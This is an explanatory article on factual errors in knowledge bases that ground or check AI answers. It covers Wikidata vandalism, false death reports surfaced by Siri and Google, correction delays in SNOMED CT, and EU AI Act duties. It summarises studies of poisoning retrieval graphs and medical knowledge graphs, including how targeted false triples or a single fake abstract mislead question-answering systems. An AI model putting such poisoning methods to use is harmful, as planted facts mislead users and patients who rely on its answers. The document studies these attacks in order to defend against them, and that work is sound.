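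The same slant appears in tests of what models know. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined papers describing 30 widely used benchmarks and the questions in 20 of them. All but one of the benchmarks were in English, and several had too many questions about men, Christianity and the West. A model's total score on such a test can mislead even if every answer in the answer key is correct. If 90% of the questions are about Western subjects, a model that answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the others scores 91.5%. That score is a poor guide to how often the model will be wrong for users elsewhere.

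## Vandalism and deliberate false entries

Most errors in a knowledge base are accidents, but some people enter false statements on purpose. Many are vandals who do it as a joke or an insult, while others hope to gain from it. The Signpost (2015) reports that search-optimisation specialists could edit Freebase to manipulate Google's Knowledge Graph, the database behind the fact boxes in its search results.

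### Why deliberate errors are harder to find

An accidental error can affect any fact, including one that nobody looks up, but someone who plants an error can choose a fact that many people ask about and word the false entry to satisfy all of the knowledge base's constraints.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate an overall error rate but a very poor way to find a few planted facts. Suppose someone plants 50 false facts in a knowledge base of 100 million. The chance that a random sample of 200 facts includes at least one of them is

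1 − (1 − 50 / 100,000,000)^200 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. To have an even chance of finding one, an auditor would have to check about 1.4 million facts, which would take one person nearly five working years at 25 seconds each.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, measured how much the choice of false facts matters. They added up to 20 false triples per question to the graphs behind four question-answering systems. In one test they chose triples that would lead to a particular wrong answer, and in another they made random changes to triples about the same entity. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, on the WebQSP questions:

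| System | No false triples | Random false triples | Chosen false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| G-Retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |

The chosen triples lowered RoG's score about eleven times as much as the random ones did. Experiments that add random errors to a graph can therefore greatly underestimate the harm from deliberate ones.

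Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR did better than RoG because it uses a general-purpose language model to pick its final answer. But when they had GPT-4 write RoG's final answers, the score still fell from 61.3 to 37.3, so a more capable model may not be much of a defence on its own. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may be better at ignoring false triples.

False facts can also enter a graph through the documents a program reads to build it. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) studied a graph built from 3.8 million medical papers. Researchers use such graphs to rank drugs by relevance to a disease. For 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs tested, a single false abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, probably because there were fewer genuine papers about them.

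A high rank might lead a researcher to study a drug, but much more would have to happen before a doctor prescribed it. The result also provides little evidence about SNOMED CT, where human editors decide what to include. But it matters for checkers that rely on automatically built graphs, because someone who tampers with the graph could get false claims past them.

### False reports of deaths

In July 2018, a boy asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, how old the comic-book writer Stan Lee was. Siri replied that Lee had died on 2 July, although he was still alive. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traces the mistake to a user who had added a date of death to Lee's Wikidata entry. Siri was still giving the wrong answer the next morning, according to *Siri Was Telling People Stan Lee Died Yesterday* (2018). Gizmodo reports that the incident appeared to last less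 than a day and that Apple declined to comment.

On 12 August 2026, Google's fact box for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed that day as the date of his death. The false date came from Wikipedia. According to the timeline in tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*, someone rewrote the opening of Altman's Wikipedia article at 09:47 UTC to claim he had been assassinated. A volunteer reversed the edit at 10:29, but a user posted a screenshot of Google's box with the false date at 12:36, so the error may have lasted about two hours longer on Google than on Wikipedia.

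Google removed the date the same day and explained that vandalism of public sources can affect its search results. *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that several accounts briefly put the claim back on Wikipedia. Wikipedia then restricted editing of the article to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

Other systems can copy a false entry before it is corrected, even if the correction is very fast. On 31 May 2018, someone added "Nazism" to the list of the California Republican Party's ideologies on Wikipedia. The edit lasted less than a minute, but Google had already copied it, according to Poynter (2018). Google told Poynter that more than 99.9% of the Wikipedia edits that appear in its fact boxes are not vandalism.

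A system that reads its source live can show vandalism before editors remove it. When vandals repeatedly replaced Donald Trump's picture on Wikipedia with an obscene one, Siri switched back and forth between the two for about two hours, according to iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*. Apple then had Siri show web results instead.

Copying a source less often makes a system less likely to pick up vandalism, but any vandalism it picks up stays longer. Suppose a false entry lasts 42 minutes and a system copies its source once a day, at a random time. The chance of copying the false entry is 42 minutes out of 1,440, or about 3%, but if the system copies it, the error stays for 24 hours. On average, the system shows the error for 3% of 24 hours, or about 42 minutes, the same as if it read the source live.

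### How much vandalism Wikidata gets

The most detailed counts are about ten years old. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) covers 82 million edits that people made by hand between October 2012 and June 2016. Trusted editors reversed 198,147 of these, or 0.24%, with a tool meant mainly for vandalism. In a sample of 1,000 such reversals from an earlier version of the data, 86% undid actual vandalism.

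Editors probably missed much more vandalism than they caught. The researchers also inspected 1,000 edits that nobody had reversed and found 11 cases of vandalism. From this they estimate that editors missed about 800,000 cases, which would mean that editors caught fewer than one in five. Eleven cases are a weak basis for such a large estimate, but even if editors missed only half that many, they missed about twice as many as they caught. Some of the missed vandalism may have since disappeared, because an editor can correct a false value without realising that someone entered it on purpose.

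An earlier study, *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* by Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2015), looked at what vandals change. About 57% of the vandalism was in text, such as names and descriptions. Another 40% was in structured content, such as triples and links to Wikipedia, and met all the formatting constraints. Vandals often targeted footballers and pop stars, but 70% of cases were the only recorded vandalism of that entry, so an entry's history is a poor guide to whether someone will vandalise it.

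Some Wikidata vandals seem to have wanted their changes to appear elsewhere. Entries that help generate important Wikipedia pages made up 13% of the 1,000 most vandalised entries but only 8% of the 1,000 most edited. Nobody seems to know how often people vandalise Wikipedia or Wikidata to influence search engines or AI systems. The Wikimedia Foundation told Poynter in 2018 that it had no data on vandalism aimed at other platforms.

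### Reviewing edits

Anonymous users committed 86% of the vandalism in the 2015 study, but only about 12% of their edits were vandalism. Banning them would also have prevented about 680,000 edits that weren't vandalism.

Wikidata uses software to pick out suspicious edits for people to review. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes a program that caught 89% of vandalism while reducing reviewers' workload by 98%. The program relied heavily on information about the user who made the edit, which makes it less useful against someone with an established account.

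*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer detector that relies more on the content of an edit. It turns each change into text and has a small language model estimate whether other editors will reverse it. To find 99% of the vandalism in the test data, reviewers using the new detector would have to read 29% of edits, compared with 55% using Wikidata's existing system. To find 90%, they would have to read 9%.

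About 6% of edits in the test data were vandalism, a much higher share than on Wikidata itself. At the 0.24% rate from the earlier study, reviewers would need to read about 24% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism, or 4% to find 90%. Wikidata received about 170,000 manual edits a day in mid-2016, so reviewers would have had to read roughly 41,000 edits a day to find 99% of the vandalism, or 7,000 to find 90%.

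These figures also depend on which edits people reversed, so unnoticed vandalism counts as a good edit. An experienced editor's judgments on a separate sample gave a similar result, but a single editor can also miss a plausible false fact. Review is also weaker in some languages, and vandalism of non-English text lasts more than twice as long as vandalism of English text.

### Protecting entries and delaying their use

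Wikidata's editors have agreed to restrict editing of every entry that at least 500 Wikimedia pages use, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, a site where developers track their work. They keep the list of unprotected entries private, presumably because it would show vandals where they could do the most damage. But the threshold counts only Wikimedia pages, so it could exclude an entry that few of them use but that is important to a medical chatbot.

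The restrictions can also interfere with ordinary maintenance. They can prevent the move or deletion of a Wikipedia page from reaching the matching Wikidata entry, which breaks links between language editions. A contributor to another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator suggests protecting particular kinds of statement instead of whole entries, and compares this to MusicBrainz, a music database that requires a seven-day review for edits to certain kinds of data.

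Developers can add a similar delay to their own systems by using a new statement only after it has stayed in the knowledge base for a set time. A one-day delay would probably have kept out the false claims about Lee, Altman and the California Republican Party. But it would also delay news of real deaths and new drug warnings, and it would not stop false entries that nobody notices.

For some facts, requiring a second source may work better than imposing a delay. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, points out that no major news outlet had reported Altman's death. If Google had required confirmation from one, it could have rejected the false date of death immediately and still reported real deaths quickly. This check works only if the second source has not copied the first.

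### Trusted sources and signed releases

Developers who build a graph from documents can restrict it to sources they trust. Yang and colleagues found that a graph built from peer-reviewed papers was harder to manipulate than one of the same size built from preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. But excluding preprints often means losing the earliest information about a new drug.

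Filtering out suspicious links also helped, but the strictest filter removed the most links, and some of those were probably true. A separate GPT-4 filter was less effective, and even its strict setting let through 78.2% of the false abstracts.

A signed release lets developers detect changes made to a knowledge base after its publisher released it. The publisher uses a secret key to create a digital signature for the file, and developers check it with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one triple, the check fails. But the signature does not show that the contents are true. If someone made a signed copy of Wikidata while it contained a false date of death, the copy would include that date and its signature would still be valid.

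### Monitoring the facts that people use most

Developers can log which facts their system retrieves and check the most frequent ones. Suppose the 50 planted facts are all among the 10,000 that a chatbot retrieves most often. A random sample of 200 from those 10,000 has about a 64% chance of including at least one planted fact, compared with 0.01% for a sample of the same size from the whole knowledge base.

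One person could check all 10,000 facts in about 70 hours, at 25 seconds each, and afterwards review only those that had changed. This check would miss a planted fact about a rare disease if few people asked about it, even though the error could seriously harm those who did.

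## Whether moving errors into a knowledge base makes them easier to correct

A knowledge base with many errors may still be worth relying on if people can correct it easily. Supporters such as Chaudhri point out that anyone can read an entry, trace it to a source and correct it for all users at once, while a false fact in a language model is hard to locate and change.

### Correcting a model directly

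Model editing changes a small share of a model's parameters to try to correct it without retraining. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine recent methods on two small models. The edits deliberately introduced false facts, such as that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English. After that edit, a model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", but it also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this kind of negation test on all four datasets.

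A corrected fact should also change the conclusions that depend on it. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods of editing models, with 100 single edits each, and the edited models got logically implied facts right in only 19% to 26% of tests. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that putting the corrected fact in the prompt works better. Grounding a model in a knowledge base does this, which supports the argument that knowledge bases make errors easier to correct.

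Developers also replace their models often, and a new model may not repeat an old mistake. But someone who publishes a correction online can't tell whether the next model will learn it. Lydia Pintscher of Wikidata told The Verge that adding information to Wikidata could be better than publishing a lot of content and waiting for ChatGPT to retrain and "maybe, or maybe not" take it into account.

### Finding an error and its source

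Wikidata keeps every version of an entry, with the time, the user and often a comment, so a reader can usually find out who added a false date. Tracing errors across all of Wikidata is harder. Cortés and colleagues explain that the full history comes in 2,125 files, which contain complete copies of each entry rather than lists of changes. Their searchable version lets a researcher count, for example, how many edits to a property came from bots.

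Even so, visible errors can go uncorrected for years. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals had retracted because of errors, misconduct or other problems. About 72% needed correction, because editors had added them before the retraction, or afterward without a warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years, although a public database lists retractions. The study counted only corrections visible in an article's main text, so some citations may have had a warning in the reference list. Citations flagged by a bot tended to be corrected sooner.

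Wikidata's constraint violations also last a long time, even though a program can find them automatically. Counts by Ferranti and colleagues imply that about a third of the violations present in 2019 were still there in 2023. For rules that allow only one value, the share was about three quarters. Many of the other violations disappeared because editors changed the rule rather than the fact.

### How long a correction takes to arrive

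Suppose a US doctor reports a missing is-a relation in SNOMED CT on 16 April. SNOMED International aims to acknowledge requests within seven working days and reviews those submitted between 16 April and 13 October for release by the following January, according to its *Service Level Agreement for International CRS*. The US edition includes this content later. The March 2025 edition, for example, contained January's international content, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025). On that schedule, the doctor's correction could take ten and a half months to reach the US edition. New Zealand published its edition only twice a year, according to Te Whatu Ora's *Guidelines for requesting changes to SNOMED CT content* (2022).

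Hospitals then need software that uses the new edition. The US government's health IT office, ONC, sets minimum versions for certified record systems. ONC (2024) gave developers until the end of 2025 to move the family-history function from the September 2015 edition to the March 2022 one. Developers are allowed to use a newer edition, but ONC's *Family health history* still lists the March 2022 edition as the standard. A certified product can therefore lack corrections that are more than four years old.

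An edit to Wikidata is public immediately, but copies of the data can be more than a year out of date. When Wikidata's plain-language search service opened in October 2025, its embeddings came from a September 2024 copy, according to Wikidata's *Vector Database*. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access* reports that a version based on May 2026 data arrived on 17 July 2026, 22 months after the first copy. Updates can be much faster. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a search system at a scientific facility that picks up changed records daily without rebuilding its whole index.

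Correcting an entry fixes the error only in systems that read the live entry. Trained models and benchmark answer keys keep the old version until someone updates them too.

### Who may make the correction

Anyone can edit most of Wikidata, which makes corrections fast but also allows vandalism. SNOMED International is much stricter. According to its *Adjudication for Content Requests*, authors check whether a proposed change is useful internationally, duplicates existing content or conflicts with a larger project. Several clinician editors review content and settle conflicts by consensus, as the organization's *Content Development* explains. They also have to weigh the need for a change against its impact, since even a correct change can break a program that depends on the old entry.

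These rules can make it hard to correct many errors at once. Without a special arrangement, each country or other submitter can make at most 150 requests of the same type in a half-year period. One audit described earlier suggested 982 missing relations. If experts confirmed 79% of them, the same share as in the audit's sample, submitting the confirmed ones would take six periods, or three years. If SNOMED International asks for clarification and doesn't get it, it closes the request after 60 days, with no right of appeal.

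The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Requirements for external editors of SNOMED CT International Release* acknowledges that SNOMED CT's size can delay requested changes and internal quality fixes. Trained and certified outside editors can now add content directly, which should reduce these delays.

### The case against a shared source

If every hospital relies on the same drug database, one false entry can affect them all at once. Suppose a shared database is wrong about 2% of facts, while three smaller ones are each wrong about 5%. The shared one is more accurate than any of the others. But if the three make independent errors, a pharmacist who follows the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time:

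3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

Supporters can reply that language models often share errors too, and that one correction to the database can help every hospital.

People may also be less likely to question an official source. Shi and colleagues found that editors were slower to correct citations of retracted papers that other researchers had cited often, perhaps because such papers seemed more authoritative. This finding is a correlation and concerns papers rather than databases, but an official code could plausibly have the same effect.

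Some entries are editorial decisions that look like facts. In an example from Ferranti and colleagues, a Wikidata rule bars editors from entering Guam, American Samoa or two other US territories as a person's country of citizenship, and requires them to enter the United States instead. This is correct for Guam, where people are generally US citizens from birth. But people born in American Samoa are generally US nationals without being citizens, so an editor who followed the rule could enter a false statement, and a checker using that statement would reject a correct answer.

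A knowledge base may also be a poor standard for judging answers because people built it for another purpose. According to its US release notes, SNOMED CT is for "indexing, storing, retrieving, and aggregating clinical data". A billing code may cover several diseases that insurers treat alike, so a checker that relied on the code could accept advice for the wrong disease.

None of these objections shows that a model would do better without the knowledge base. To find that out, a developer has to test the same model with and without it, using answers that people have checked against other sources. The result can also change. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of questions on a subject and a knowledge base about 4%, so replacing the model's answers with the stored ones helps. Each year, a new model halves the error rate, while neglect adds one percentage point to the knowledge base's:

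| | Model alone | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% wrong | 4% wrong |
| After one year | 5% | 5% |
| After two years | 2.5% | 6% |

After two years, replacing the model's answers would more than double the number of errors. Many of the experiments described earlier used models from 2023 or 2024, so they probably overstate how much a knowledge base helps current models with well-known facts. A knowledge base should remain more useful for private records and recent events, which a model may never have seen in training.

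### Controls that developers can use

Developers can keep their system on a fixed version of a knowledge base and run regression tests before switching to a new one. A program runs the same questions through the system with each version, and people review any answers that differ. The tests also need questions with known answers, because an error in both versions produces no difference. A test patient with amiodarone's new code would have revealed the fault in the alert that stopped working. SNOMED International has software for testing its releases, according to the software directory StackShare, but each hospital still has to test its own rules. A fixed version also keeps its old errors, so developers need a way to apply urgent corrections between updates.

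Each statement should have a source and a date. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) describes a store that records when each version of a passage became active, when another replaced it, and which version came before. If a company also logs which version it used for each answer, it can find the users who received a wrong answer. But these dates record only changes to the store. If a firm changes its chief executive in March and the store adds the new name in June, the system also needs the March date to answer a question about who led the firm in April.

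Developers also have to decide what to do with a claim that a checker labels "unknown" because the knowledge base does not cover it. A trivia app might show the claim with a warning, while a prescribing system might send it to a pharmacist.

Requiring two sources to agree can remove most errors, but only if the sources are independent. Suppose two independent sources are each wrong about 5% of facts and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer a tenth of the time. About 0.03% of the answers they agree on would be wrong, and they would disagree on almost 10% of facts. If half of each source's errors instead came from a common origin, about 2.6% of the agreed answers would be wrong.

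*Unveiling discrepancies* (Wikimedia Deutschland, 2024) describes the Mismatch Finder, a tool that lets people review disagreements between Wikidata and outside sources. Students at Purdue University used it to report differences between Wikidata and six of these sources. About 0.5% of birth years differed from the International Chess Federation's, while 30% of the entries compared with Find a Grave, a website about burials, had a mismatch. These are not error rates for Wikidata, because either side may be wrong. The tool was not widely used in 2024, so many disagreements probably never reached an editor.

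### Correcting one publication date

Wikimedia Deutschland gives the example of a book dated 1996 in Wikidata and 1998 in another source. With some invented details, a developer could handle the disagreement like this:

1. A model answers that the book came out in 1998. The checker finds 1996 in its copy of Wikidata and marks the date as disputed instead of replacing it.
2. The program reads the live entry in case an editor has already corrected it. The date is still 1996. Its only reference is a bookseller's website, and the edit history shows that a bot added it.
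3. The program finds 1998 in a national library's catalogue, which did not copy its date from Wikidata or the bookseller.
4. The developer uploads both dates to the Mismatch Finder with a link to the catalogue. Editors who have switched on the tool's alerts see a banner on the book's entry.
5. An editor finds a scan of the copyright page, which gives 1998 as the year of first publication. The bookseller had confused the book with another of the same title.
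6. The editor corrects the entry and looks for other dates that the bot took from the same website.
7. The developer updates the local copy, reruns the regression tests and adds a question about this book. If the old date is also in an answer key or training data, the developer corrects it there too.

The entry changes as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Current date | 1996 | 1998 |
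| Reference | Bookseller's website | Library catalogue and copyright page |
| Deprecated date | None | 1996, which belongs to another book |

If the copyright page had shown 1996 and the catalogue had described a later reprint, the editor would have left Wikidata's date alone. The developer would then have corrected the model's answer, for example by giving it the Wikidata date in the prompt. Wikidata's *Mismatch Finder* leaves people to decide whether to change Wikidata. People also have to upload the disagreements, because the tool does not search other databases for them.

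### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine. The current text of *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires that training, validation and testing data be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Developers must also consider where the data came from and look for gaps.

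These duties would cover training text or test questions made from a knowledge base. They do not clearly cover a knowledge base that a system consults only when answering users. According to the Commission's summary, the requirements apply to all datasets used in high-risk systems, but the summary is not legally binding, and only the three kinds of data are named in the article. The Act's separate rules on accuracy and risk management may still apply.

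None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether switching to a new version of a knowledge base would count as a significant design change.

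The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with the suppliers of their tools and components, specifying the information and help the developers need to comply. Suppliers that offer a component to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and this exemption would probably cover Wikidata. A company that builds a high-risk system on Wikidata would then still have to comply with the Act, but this rule would not entitle it to help from Wikidata's volunteers.
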